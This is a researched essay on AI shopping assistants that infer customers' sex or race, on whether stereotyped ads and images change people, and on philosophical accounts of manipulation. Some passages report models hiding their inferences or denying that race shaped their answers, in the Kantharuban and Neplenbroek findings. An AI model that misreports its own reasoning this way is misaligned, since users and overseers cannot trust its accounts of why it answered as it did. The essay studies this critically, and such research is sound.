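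The models scored between 0.67 and 0.70 on F1, a measure that combines the share of a model's guesses that are right with the share of a group's members it finds. The researchers call this moderate accuracy, but it could be worse, because the paper's definition of F1 fits two readings. If the score is an average for both sexes, random guessing would score about 0.5. If it covers only women, who made up 51.6% of the buyers, a model that always answered "female" would score 0.68.

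The models' reasons were mostly stereotypes. They linked cosmetics and household goods with women, and tools, electronics and car accessories with men. They also applied these rules inconsistently. Google's Gemma 3 treated books as neutral in one explanation and as a sign of a female buyer in another. It counted one man's tooth whiteners and skin cleansers as evidence that he was a woman, although 17.2% of the men in the data had bought such products.

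Some of the models' associations were also the opposite of what people actually bought. Women in the data were more likely than men to have bought DVD players and vehicle lift kits, but the models linked both with men. A few of these reversals may be due to chance, because the researchers compared many product categories and some had as few as 33 entries.

Telling the models to avoid stereotypes lowered their scores by less than 0.01 on average, and they declined to answer in 2 to 7% of cases. They probably could not have followed this instruction, because guessing a person's sex from a shopping list requires generalising about what men and women buy.

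An assistant that recommends shoes doesn't normally say whether it has guessed anything about the customer. To find out whether models make such guesses, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, ran 14,000 scripted conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and personality with three small open models. They used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the numbers inside a model which group the model has placed the user in. They had trained it on introductions in which users either stated their group or revealed nothing.

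When users talked about things stereotypically linked with Asian people, such as miso soup, the probe classified Gemma 2's user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The probe might partly be detecting Asian topics rather than an inference about the user, but the inference also showed up in some replies. After one such conversation, the user asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

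When users directly asked the models to identify the user's race or sex, at most 2% of answers named the stereotyped group. A shopper therefore can't find out what an assistant has assumed about her just by asking.

### From the group to the product

Once a model has placed a shopper in a group, its suggestions depend on what it has learned about that group. *Algorithms Propagate Gender Bias in the Marketplace with Consumers' Cooperation* (Rathee, Banker and colleagues, 2023) found that algorithms trained on online text associate women with less flattering consumer traits than men, such as investing on impulse instead of planning.

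In *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend ten products for each of 15 groups, which combined five races with three genders, and to explain why each product would suit that group. They repeated the request 15 times per group, which produced 225 replies.

The researchers used log-odds to find the words that distinguish one group's recommendations from another's. In their made-up example, 14 of the 28 words recommended to Asian women are "rice", compared with none of the 12 words recommended to White men. The odds of "rice" are the number of times it appears divided by the number of other words, so the odds are 14/14, or 1, for the women and 0/12, or 0, for the men.

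A zero would make the comparison impossible, because zero has no logarithm. The method therefore adds a small amount to each count, based on how common the word is overall. "Rice" makes up 14 of the 40 words, or 0.35, so the method adds 0.35 to each count of "rice" and 0.65 to each count of other words:

log-odds = ln(14.35 ÷ 14.65) − ln(0.35 ÷ 12.65) ≈ 3.57

This means that the odds of "rice" are about 35 times higher for Asian women. With so few words, however, the difference could be an accident. The method estimates the uncertainty from the same four numbers and divides the log-odds by it:

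z = 3.57 ÷ √(1/14.35 + 1/14.65 + 1/0.35 + 1/12.65) ≈ 2.03

A z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant, so "rice" only just passes that threshold. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the zero count for men, because a few more replies could easily have included the word. The paper reports a z of 2.28, partly because it uses a count of 25 words for the women when its table has 28, and partly because its log-odds change from 3.774 to 3.422 between two steps.

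In the real replies, the words that distinguished recommendations for Black people included "hair", "oil", "beard" and "lotion". For Asian people they included "facial", "cream", "tea" and "rice", and for White people "headphones", "smartwatch" and "bottle". No word significantly distinguished recommendations for Latino people.

The results for men and women are unclear because the paper's text contradicts its table. The table lists eight significant words for men, including "shaver", "smartwatch" and "speaker", and none for women. The text reports none for men and six for women, including "headphones" and "smartwatch". Another table lists exactly those six words for White people, so they were probably copied from the wrong row.

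The prompt is a more serious problem because it named a group, gave no other information about the shopper, and asked why that group would need each product. A model that ignored race and sex would have failed to follow the instruction. The study therefore shows which products GPT-4o links with each group when asked to, but not whether a shopper's race or sex would change its suggestions in an ordinary request, such as one for headphones.

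### When the shopper only hints

Kantharuban and colleagues tested for that kind of unprompted shift in recommendations of universities and neighbourhoods rather than products. They sent about 120,000 requests to seven models. Some users stated their race, some mentioned an interest or organisation associated with it, some wrote in a dialect, and some revealed nothing. The researchers then used government statistics to calculate what share of the people in each recommended place were of the user's race.

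Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended neighbourhoods that were 12.5% Black on average when users revealed nothing about themselves. When a Black user's race was stated or implied, the average was 36.5% if the model later agreed that race had influenced its answer, and 17.1% if it denied this. Across the models, references to interests and organisations consistently shifted the recommendations, while dialect had very little effect.

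Dialect mattered more in a study that did include products. *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues, 2026) gave models lists of restaurants or Walmart products and asked for the best 20. Llama 3.1 70B picked about six more Indian restaurants when the request mixed Hindi and English than when it was in Southern American English. It also picked more sports, home, clothing and exercise products, and fewer beauty and personal care products. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models reacted least to dialect.

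The restaurant result fits an obvious stereotype, but the product results don't. Some of the shift may also come from differences in what the prompts say. In one example, "I'm hungry" became "I'm dying of hunger" in the mixed version, which also asked for "tasty food". To isolate the effect of dialect, the researchers would need to know how much the picks change between two phrasings in the same dialect.

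A shopper's grammar or profession can also signal their sex. Many languages mark the speaker's sex in ordinary grammar, so a woman writing in them may be unable to ask for advice without disclosing it. *Beyond Names* (2026) found that such markers alone produced up to 76% of the bias that names did in commercial models' educational recommendations. *Implicit bias in LLMs* found that GPT-4's financial advice was less risky and more patronising when a user's profession implied a woman rather than a man. But professions also differ in pay, and people who earn less have good reason to take fewer risks, so a fair comparison has to match users on income.

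A study's conclusions about bias can depend on which clues it gives the assistant about a user's identity. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, signalled the same identities in six ways, including names, direct statements and earlier conversations, and collected more than 10 million replies to requests for advice and writing. The clues had broadly similar effects, but the differences between groups varied enough to alter findings about bias. Direct statements such as "I am female" tended to produce larger differences than subtler clues. Real shoppers seldom state their identity so directly, so studies that rely on such statements may exaggerate bias.

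### Evidence from newer models

Much of this research used models that developers have since replaced. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tested 12 models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model received three facts about an invented person, such as her job and a hobby, then did six tasks, including choosing a $100 birthday gift. Another model checked every claim about the person in the replies, and agreed with a human checker 95% of the time on whether a claim went too far.

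Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of its claims had no proper basis in the three facts. On average, 31.1% of claims were invented and 10.5% were stereotypes. Some tasks almost forced the models to make things up, since nobody can describe a stranger's apartment from three facts about her. The rate was lowest, at about 27%, for concrete tasks like choosing a gift.

An unfounded guess may also outlast the conversation if the assistant saves it. In a small test over eight rounds, most models kept adding guesses to a stored profile, and the fastest to add them removed almost none. But the test used only two invented people, and the models were instructed to preserve what they had already stored.

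There is less direct evidence on products. The Advertising Research Foundation summarises research in which stated and implied gender changed the product categories, brands, wording and price information in AI recommendations. The summary gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the changes were.

Any audit of product recommendations also has to allow for chance. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put each of 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times. The recommended products often changed between repeats of the same question. If, for example, the lists from two identical requests typically have 60% of their products in common, a 60% overlap between a man's list and a woman's would not be evidence of stereotyping.

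They also compared the chatbots that consumers use with the APIs that software developers use to access the same companies' models. When asked the same question moments apart, ChatGPT and its API shared only 12% of their source websites, and Gemini and its API shared about 15%. Xu, Potka and Thomo collected their replies through OpenAI's API, so shoppers using ChatGPT may have seen different replies.

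### Stereotypes in sales copy

An assistant that knows nothing about a shopper can still show her a stereotype if the product description contains one. Kelly, Tahaei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Gender Bias in AI-Generated Product Descriptions*, started with 10,000 descriptions that AI had written for eBay. Reviewers flagged the doubtful ones, and experts identified the problems, which included assumptions about who would use a product and an emphasis on women's looks.

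The researchers then measured how often two models made such mistakes. More than 14% of the clothing descriptions from eBay's own model contained language about body size that excluded some buyers. GPT-3.5 wrote calls to action, such as "order now!", 5.5 percentage points more often for men's products than for women's. Every visitor to a listing reads the same description, so these faults appear whether or not a system has correctly guessed who is reading.

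Models also change their style depending on who will read a message. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models pairs of requests that differed only in the recipient's sex. When Llama 3.3 wrote a message inviting a brother to learn a language, it mentioned careers and a new skill, but for a sister it mentioned spending quality time together. All 13 models wrote warmer, more emotional messages for women and more direct ones for men. The difference was larger for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.1, so newer models don't necessarily stereotype less.

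Advertising slogans vary by group, as those personal messages did. Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025), in *Towards Equitable AI*, had ChatGPT write 1,700 slogans for financial products, aimed at 17 groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age and income. The slogans stressed different themes for different groups. As with the product recommendations for 15 groups, the prompts asked for tailored text, so some difference was inevitable. A bank could reasonably mention pensions more often to people near retirement.

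### When a group difference helps

Some differences between groups affect which products suit people. Many Black customers have tightly coiled hair and need different products from people with straight hair. An assistant that ignored race might recommend whatever suits the majority. Kantharuban and colleagues found something similar in recommendations of places to live and study, where users who revealed nothing about themselves got suggestions close to those for White users.

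AI assistants could use a person's sex, race or age only when asked to. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that listen to speech against this rule. In one task, the user asked for a product suited to the speaker, and the choices were identical except for a label such as "Men's" or "Women's" razor. In another, the models had to continue a conversation in which the speaker's sex or age was irrelevant. Most models were poor at using the voice when asked. Telling them the speaker's sex or age in writing helped, but it also made them stereotype more when nobody had asked them to use that information.

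The rule may be too strict for shopping. A customer who writes "I'm Black and I need a conditioner" hasn't explicitly asked for personalisation, but she presumably mentioned her race because she wants the assistant to use it. Kantharuban and colleagues treat a deliberate statement like this as a request. Neither approach settles what the assistant should do when a customer mentions race only in passing, or when the assistant has guessed it.

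Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether an assistant's suggestions suit individuals, because stereotyping can raise it. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that demographic profiles helped five of seven models match people's values more accurately on average, but only by treating individuals as more typical of their group. A higher average can therefore hide bad advice for people who differ from their group.

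A better test is whether the assistant still makes the suggestion when the shopper states a need that contradicts it. If a man says he is Black and asks for gift ideas for himself, hair oil may be a defensible guess, but not if he adds that he shaves his head. To run the test, an auditor would send the same request many times under men's and women's names, first without the relevant need and then with it. The invented figures below show how often two assistants might recommend beginners' shoes.

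| Request | Man's name | Woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| "Which running shoes should I buy?" (both assistants) | 30% | 50% |
| The same, plus "I run 20 km a week" (assistant A) | 5% | 5% |
| The same, plus "I run 20 km a week" (assistant B) | 5% | 20% |

Assistant A stops relying on an assumption about women once it has better information. Assistant B's gap shrinks only from 20 points to 15, so the runner's name still affects its suggestions after she has told it how far she runs.

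None of these studies ran this test on product suggestions, but two came close. Sun and colleagues included people who defied a stereotype, such as a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The models made unfounded claims about them less often than about people who fitted a stereotype (37.0% compared with 44.8%), so unusual facts seem to reduce the guessing a little.

Neplenbroek and colleagues had users state their identity and then talk about things associated with another group. Using a probe, they found that Llama assigned users the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of these conversations. They could largely correct these mistakes by adjusting the model's internal numbers towards the stated identity. When users hadn't stated an identity, adjusting the numbers towards "no information" failed, and the replies mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

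An assistant could pass the test with contradicting needs and still stereotype people who say little about themselves, which may be most shoppers. Half of the 117 real questions that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used were no longer than eight words. An assistant can address this by asking about the shopper's needs. Her hair texture or how far she runs are more useful to know than her race or sex. The chatbots in that audit asked a question in 82 to 97% of the replies that recommended something, but those replies also named products, so the shopper saw the default suggestion before she could answer.

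## Whether stereotyped ads and suggestions change people

A toy shop's recommender that shows craft sets to girls and science kits to boys repeats a stereotype, but it doesn't necessarily change the children. A girl who sees only craft sets might come to think that science isn't for her, or she might ignore the suggestions and ask for a microscope. If she does lose interest, she will click on fewer science kits, which will make the shop's recommendations look justified.

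Audits have found many systems that repeat stereotypes. Fewer studies test whether this changes people's beliefs or self-image, and most of those measure the effect within minutes. Nearly all research on whether changed behaviour then feeds back into the systems' data uses simulations.

### Ads as labels

People tend to live up to what others call them. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* describes a study in which people who had given to charity were more likely to give again if somebody had called them charitable. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) tested whether an ad can have the same effect without stating a label. For example, a woman who knows she was shown an ad for an elegant restaurant because of her browsing may infer that the advertiser thinks she has refined tastes, and begin to see herself that way.

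In one experiment, 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then saw an ad for an invented restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". Everyone saw the same ad, but the researchers told some students that it matched their browsing and others that it matched their age and sex. The table gives averages from this and three similar experiments, as reported in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Can Behavioural Targeting Affect How We Think About Ourselves?*

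| Ad | What people rated | Believed the ad matched their browsing | Believed it wasn't targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant | Likelihood of buying a discount coupon | 4.18 | 3.56 |
| Luxury watch | Their own sophistication | 5.15 | 4.36 |
| Environmentally friendly speaker | How green their habits were | 4.71 | 4.44 |
| Hot chocolate, shown to people with little interest in the outdoors | How outdoorsy they were | 2.23 | 3.71 |

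Merely thinking about sophistication didn't explain the watch result, because people the researchers prompted to think about it beforehand averaged only 4.54. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) reports that people who thought the environmental speaker ad matched their browsing were also more inclined to give to an environmental cause.

Students who thought the restaurant ad matched their age and sex averaged 3.39, no higher than those who thought it wasn't targeted. A young woman learns nothing new about herself from an ad aimed at young women, so openly demographic targeting may do little to people's self-image. But people are seldom told when an advertising system has relied on their sex, and much of the browsing data these systems use correlates with it. A woman could easily think that an ad she was shown because of a stereotype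 reflects her own behaviour.

The hot chocolate experiment suggests that people are most susceptible to labels that push them further in the direction they already lean. It had 269 participants and two versions of the ad, one with an outdoor theme and one with an indoor theme. Keen outdoor people rated themselves most outdoorsy, at 6.32, when they thought the outdoor version matched their browsing. The low score of 2.23 came from people who thought an ad that suited them, presumably the indoor version, matched theirs. The outdoor version had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors, according to Ohio State University. An ad that stereotypes women as nervous investors would therefore do little to a confident woman, but it might discourage one who already had doubts.

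These effects may be uncommon in everyday browsing, because they depend on people knowing that an ad reflects their behaviour. A small blue icon called AdChoices is meant to show this, but few people know what it means. The researchers also faked the targeting, mostly measured ratings rather than purchases, and tested labels like "green" and "sophisticated" that most people would be glad to accept.

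Petro (2020), in *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, studied unflattering labels, such as those implied by ads for weight loss or wrinkle cream. The experiment found some evidence that these ads temporarily change how people see themselves. It found no evidence that feeling watched explained the change or that people's self-esteem affected it, but with 120 participants in five groups, it could easily have missed either. Petro also cites a 2018 study by French in which career recommendations based on women's Facebook data influenced how the women saw themselves. Such recommendations are closer to stereotyped suggestions than restaurant ads are.

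Stating a stereotype in an ad can put customers off. UCLA Anderson Review describes a Facebook campaign by the researchers Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia that showed ads for a hard seltzer to more than 135,000 women. Half saw a version that began "You're a woman" and described the drink as "FOR WOMEN", and the other half saw neutral wording. The gendered version got fewer clicks. As with other tests on Facebook, some of the difference could be due to how the platform chose who saw each version.

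### Pictures of who does a job

Studies of image search offer better evidence on beliefs about groups. A search engine chooses and orders pictures much as a shop's recommender chooses and orders products, and its choices can exaggerate real differences. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's pictures of 685 occupations with American employment figures. The average occupation was about 54% male in the employment figures and 57 to 58% male in the pictures.

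In an experiment, 423 Americans each looked up 22 occupations and uploaded either a picture from Google Images or a description from Google News. A control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women (−1) or men (+1).

On average, people who had looked up pictures gave ratings 0.06 further from the neutral midpoint than the control group did. If the scale is read as a share of men and women, that is a shift of three percentage points, such as from 65% men to 68%. Ratings of some occupations shifted much more, such as "model", which people rated at −0.32 after reading descriptions and −0.62 after looking at pictures. Reading descriptions had no detectable effect compared with looking up apples, probably because a text can describe a doctor without mentioning the doctor's sex.

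The researchers also gave participants an implicit association test, which measures how much faster people sort words when the test pairs men with science and women with the liberal arts. Three days later, only the people who had looked up pictures still showed a significantly stronger association than the control group. None of these experiments followed an effect for longer, but the evidence is weak. Immediately after the searches, the difference between the picture and text groups wasn't statistically significant. Guilbeault and colleagues call the results on implicit bias suggestive, partly because the scores varied between their studies. They also didn't repeat the ratings in the retest, so we can't tell from it whether people's stated beliefs lasted.

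The follow-up, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), is about age. American census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women, but pictures online show women as younger. In an experiment, 459 people uploaded pictures of people in various occupations and guessed the age of people in each occupation. Their guesses were on average 5.46 years lower when they had uploaded a picture of a woman than when they had uploaded a picture of a man.

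That number overstates the pictures' effect. Participants chose which picture to upload, and someone who already thinks of dancers as young women would pick such a picture and guess a low age. The number also looks too large when each group is compared with the control group. People who uploaded a woman guessed ages 1.75 years lower than controls did, and people who uploaded a man guessed 0.64 years higher, a gap of only 2.4 years. Even controls, who had seen no pictures of workers, guessed 2.15 years lower for occupations they associated with women. When the researchers allowed for this, the pictures widened the gap by 0.84 years.

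The paper also says that the pictures affected hiring preferences, but the evidence for this is weaker. People in the control group preferred younger hires in occupations they associated with women, which can't show that looking at pictures of workers changed anyone's preferences.

### Showing people the opposite

If stereotyped pictures can strengthen a belief, pictures that contradict the stereotype might weaken it. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) tested this with four jobs that most Americans know nothing about, including peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). Their 130 participants said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, looked at a page of image results, and answered again. For some jobs the page showed 90% men, and for others it showed equal numbers of men and women.

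Before seeing the pictures, people mostly assumed that the worker was a man. The male-heavy pages did not significantly change this. After the balanced pages, 58% of answers named a woman, compared with 31% after the male-heavy ones. When participants then chose between a man and a woman for the job, they picked the woman about 25 percentage points more often after the balanced pages (roughly 64% versus 39%, inferred from the paper's test statistics).

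In this experiment, the stereotyped pictures mainly left an existing assumption unchanged, while the balanced ones overturned it. Another experiment, with 137 people, replaced the balanced pages with ones showing 70% women. Those pages raised the share of answers naming a woman by 32 percentage points. The male-heavy pages lowered it by 11 points, and this time the change was significant. Stereotyped pictures can therefore deepen a belief, but pictures that contradicted it had the larger effect in both experiments, as one would expect if people learn most from what surprises them.

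People had no other information about perukers, so it was reasonable for them to treat the pictures as evidence. They have seen many nurses and plumbers, so one page of pictures should change their beliefs about those jobs less. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 experiment by Kay in which image results shifted people's estimates of the proportions of men and women in occupations by about 7%. It also cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to notice biased results.

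Vlasceanu and Amodio measured answers immediately after people saw the pictures, so a shift of 25 points could have vanished by the next day. There seems to be no comparable experiment with products. Nobody has shown that showing science kits to girls who normally see craft sets makes them want science kits more, although the job experiments make it plausible.

### How a chance error survives

A recommender can treat boys and girls differently even if their tastes are identical and nothing it shows them changes their minds. Suppose both sexes click on science kits 10% of the time and on craft sets 8% of the time. The shop begins by showing each toy to 50 girls and 50 boys. By chance, three girls click on science kits and five on craft sets, while more boys click on science kits than on craft sets. With so few showings, craft sets would get more clicks than science kits in a given group about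 30% of the time.

The recommender now estimates that girls click on science kits 6% of the time and on craft sets 10% of the time, so it shows girls only craft sets. The next 2,000 girls click on the craft sets 8% of the time, which corrects that estimate. But the estimate for science kits stays at 6%, because no girl sees one. The shop now has thousands of records that appear to show that girls prefer crafts.

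The remedy is to show some customers a toy picked at random. In the last row of the table, one girl in ten is shown one of the two toys at random.

| Girls' clicks | Science kits | Craft sets |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 8% |
| After the first 50 showings of each | 3 of 50 (6%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| After 2,000 more girls, with no random display | 3 of 50 (6%) | 165 of 2,050 (8%) |
| After 2,000 more girls, with one in ten at random | 13 of 150 (8.7%) | 157 of 1,950 (8%) |

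With random display, science kits have typically moved ahead by this point, and the recommender starts showing them to girls. Once the estimates are right, one girl in twenty still sees a craft set by chance, but this loses the shop only about 10 clicks in every 10,000 visits, or 1% of the total.

Random display works here because the girls' tastes haven't changed. If a year of seeing craft sets had lowered their true interest in science kits to 7%, a random test would find 7%, and the recommender's original estimate would now be correct. The shop would have no way of knowing that its recommendations had helped cause the drop.

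### When customers become more alike

Researchers have studied such loops mainly by simulating them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, created communities of 100 artificial users with fixed tastes. In each round, every user picked the item with the highest value of:

appeal to the user × (position in the list)^−0.8

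An item in tenth place has its appeal multiplied by about 0.16, so a user will choose it over the item in first place only if it appeals to them more than six times as much. Recommendations can therefore change what people consume without changing what they like.

When the researchers trained a recommender once, users' choices became slightly more alike and then drifted back. When they retrained it every round on the choices it had influenced, similar users' choices overlapped more than they would have under perfect recommendations, and the extra overlap did not benefit the users. Those who did worst tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. This resembles stereotyping, in that the system treats a person as more typical of her group than she is, and her recorded choices then make her look more typical.

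A recommender that picked items at random avoided the effect. Chaney and colleagues also ran a preliminary test of weighting, a method that can give more importance to responses to items the system seldom shows. Weighting made users better off and their choices less alike. But weighting alone can't solve the toy shop's problem, because if girls never see a science kit, there are no responses to weight.

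*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) used real film ratings from 6,040 people, 28% of whom were women. In each of 20 rounds, three recommenders suggested films, simulated users accepted some, and the researchers added these choices to the records and retrained the recommenders. The recommenders favoured popular films in each round, which increased the popularity of the films in the records.

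For example, suppose a log holds 1,000 film choices, and the chosen films average 50 viewers each. If a recommender adds 100 choices of films that average 61 viewers, the overall average rises to 51. It will rise again if the recommender keeps suggesting films that are more popular than the log's average. Real systems don't always do this. Netflix's updates in 2025 moved viewing away from the most popular titles.

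The loop made men's and women's recorded tastes more alike, and women's changed more. Men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings, so popular films were largely films that men had watched, and women's profiles moved towards the male-dominated average. Mansoury and colleagues stress that only the recorded tastes changed, since the simulated users had no inner tastes to alter.

This is the opposite of what happened in the toy shop, where the loop separated two groups that were the same. The outcome depends on how a system generalises. A system that learns separate rules for girls and boys can preserve a false difference between them. If it relies on overall popularity instead, it can erase a real difference. Both kinds of system make poor suggestions to a woman with unusual tastes.

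### Evidence from real platforms

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, also relies on simulated results to describe how feedback loops make popular items more popular. The best evidence from a live service comes from Luo, Yao and Zhang's study of a bedtime campaign on a short-video platform. It suggests that what a system shows this week can affect what it shows next month, but the study didn't test whether this feedback loop widens differences between groups.

 

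International comparisons also fit the idea of a loop. Vlasceanu and Amodio searched Google Images for the word "person" in the main local language of 37 countries, and later of 52. Countries with greater inequality between men and women had a higher proportion of men in the results. This suggests that search results reflect the society around them. The comparison can't show that the results also make society less equal, which would require richer data on the same countries over time.

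No study has followed real shoppers over months or years to see whether stereotyped suggestions change what they want. A shop could test this by randomly assigning new customers to its ordinary recommender or to one that ignores sex and the browsing patterns that reveal it. After a year, the shop would show both groups the same random selection of products. If men's and women's clicks differed more in the group given the ordinary recommender, its suggestions would have changed customers' tastes and not just its records of them. Wayfair's experiment with personalised rankings ran for two years, so a year-long test is feasible.

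## What separates personalisation from manipulation

If a year of seeing only craft sets changed what girls wanted, the toy shop would have influenced them. Influence alone isn't manipulation, since a friend who lends a girl a microscope influences her too. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons she can weigh, and with coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative when it is neither.

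The idea that manipulation bypasses a person's judgement is vague, though it is a natural starting point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that a strict reading covers little beyond imaginary techniques such as irresistible subliminal advertising, while a loose one covers every appeal to emotion. Four accounts are meant to distinguish manipulation from other influence more exactly.

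### Hidden, misleading, disrespectful or careless

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. An influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so. For example, a shop might learn that a customer buys most when she is tired, and time its offers to those moments without telling her. On this account, covertness separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which both happen in the open.

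However, some manipulation seems to happen in the open. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) gives the example of a guilt trip, whose target often knows exactly what the other person is doing. Susser et al. would answer that someone who recognises the pressure can weigh it like any other fact, so if she gives in, she has acted on a bad reason, and if she couldn't have resisted, she was coerced. This answer preserves their definition, but it also implies that a companion app that openly begs a lonely user not to leave isn't manipulative, which is hard to accept.

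Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, instead defines manipulation by the influencer's intention. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers this the most significant attempt to clarify the concept. On this account, people ideally believe what is true, attend to what is relevant, most want to do what they think they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move her away from these ideals, as the influencer understands them. A seller can therefore manipulate a customer with a true statement, for example by bringing up a rival's product recall from fifteen years ago that he knows has no bearing on today's shoes. A charity that describes real suffering vividly, so that people give it the weight it deserves, is not manipulating them.

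One objection to Noggle is that an advertiser might sincerely believe that a car will make its owner young and attractive, and use seductive pictures to spread that belief. Noggle accepts that this isn't manipulation, just as sincerely preaching that the earth is flat isn't lying. The advertiser may still be doing something wrong. But then one of two identical advertisements can be manipulative and the other not, depending on what the advertiser believes, and the customer can't tell which kind she is looking at. Other philosophers therefore ask whether the resulting belief or emotion is actually faulty, whatever the influencer thinks.

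Nagging is also hard to explain with this approach, since a parent who finally buys a nagging child a phone may have no false beliefs or misplaced feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle proposed in 2025 that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that giving in against one's better judgement is also a mistake.

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) defines an influence as manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) describes manipulation as a failure to respect that capacity. Graphic pictures of the damage smoking does are a hard case, because they work through fear and disgust and may tell a smoker nothing new, yet they don't seem clearly manipulative. One could answer that a smoker still has plenty of time to think, and that the pictures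 direct her thinking to a real danger. The answer then depends on how much reflection is sufficient. Sunstein doubts that a precise definition is possible and thinks an approximate one is enough for making law. *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation* (Baron, 2016) proposes two changes to Sunstein's definition so that it fits better with judging actions by their effects on people's welfare.

Klenk sees manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator uses a method without caring whether it reveals reasons to do what he wants. A shop that displays "only two left" because the message increases sales, and would display it regardless of stock, is careless in this sense even when only two are left.

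The carelessness account may count too many things as manipulation. A job applicant wears a good suit to make an impression, although one outfit is little evidence of what she will be like at work, and she may not care whether it is good evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses such examples against a related view. A defender of the carelessness account could reply that dressing up is harmless manipulation. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues similarly about the small manoeuvres that make social life easier, and denies that manipulation is even typically bad. But if wearing a good suit counts as manipulation, we can no longer conclude that something is wrong just because it is manipulation.

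### Four cases from shopping

The table applies the accounts to four cases. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, and several depend on facts about the seller that a customer couldn't check.

| Case | Hidden influence | Leading astray | Disrespect for reflection | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide shoes for a runner with wide feet | No | No | No | Only if the shop ignores whether they suit her |
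| A labelled but one-sided sales pitch | Partly, if the slant is hard to see | Yes, if the seller thinks it misleads | Perhaps | Yes, if the seller cares only whether it works |
| A discount timed to distress | Yes | Yes, if the seller expects her to buy against her better judgement | Yes | Yes, if the seller cares only that she buys |
| A gift suggestion based only on sex | Probably not | Not if it is sincere | Probably not | Yes, if nobody cares whether sex is a good guide |

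If a runner returns two narrow pairs of shoes and the shop moves wide ones up her list, the recommendation seems harmless. She may not know why they are there, but the shop is serving a need without exploiting a weakness. The carelessness account is stricter. A ranking that maximises clicks is not based on why people click, so on this account the system could count as manipulative even when it shows her the right shoes. That seems harsh, but it would be useful to ask the shop whether it would change the ranking if it learned that the shoes people clicked on didn't fit them.

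A shop has to put some shoe first, but that doesn't rule out manipulation, because the shop is still responsible for the influence it deliberately chooses to have through its ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

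In the sales pitch, an assistant marks a shoe as sponsored, makes only true statements about it, and mentions drawbacks only for rival shoes. The label shows who is paying but not which drawbacks the assistant left out. Noggle counts deliberately omitting relevant facts as manipulation, so whether the pitch is manipulative depends on whether the seller thinks the missing drawbacks matter. Whether the pitch leaves customers enough room to reflect depends partly on the product, since they are more likely to check reviews of a laptop than of a pair of socks.

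The accounts differ least over offers aimed at people in distress. Suppose a shop infers from a woman's searches that her relationship has just ended, and that night sends her a genuine 30% discount on expensive shoes. The discount gives her a reason to buy them, but the timing only makes her less likely to ask whether she can afford them. If the message added "because you seem upset", the influence would no longer be hidden, but it would still reach her when she was least able to reflect. The purpose of the offer also matters, since a discount on the removal van she needs that week might use the same data and timing to help her.

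Under all four accounts, manipulation depends on the attempt to influence the person who chooses, so an unfair assumption about somebody else can go unnoticed. For example, a man asks an assistant for a present for his ten-year-old niece, and it suggests a craft set because she is a girl. He can easily think of something better, and nobody has exploited a weakness of his. The niece has the most reason to complain, but she wasn't part of the conversation.

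Stereotyping is therefore a separate fault from manipulation, and it can be worse. In Noggle's view, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears isn't manipulating anyone, because he thinks the fears are justified, but he may be doing something worse than a manipulator who only pretends to share them. A seller can also use a stereotype to manipulate, for example by telling the uncle that every normal girl wants a craft set, hoping to make him anxious about choosing anything else.

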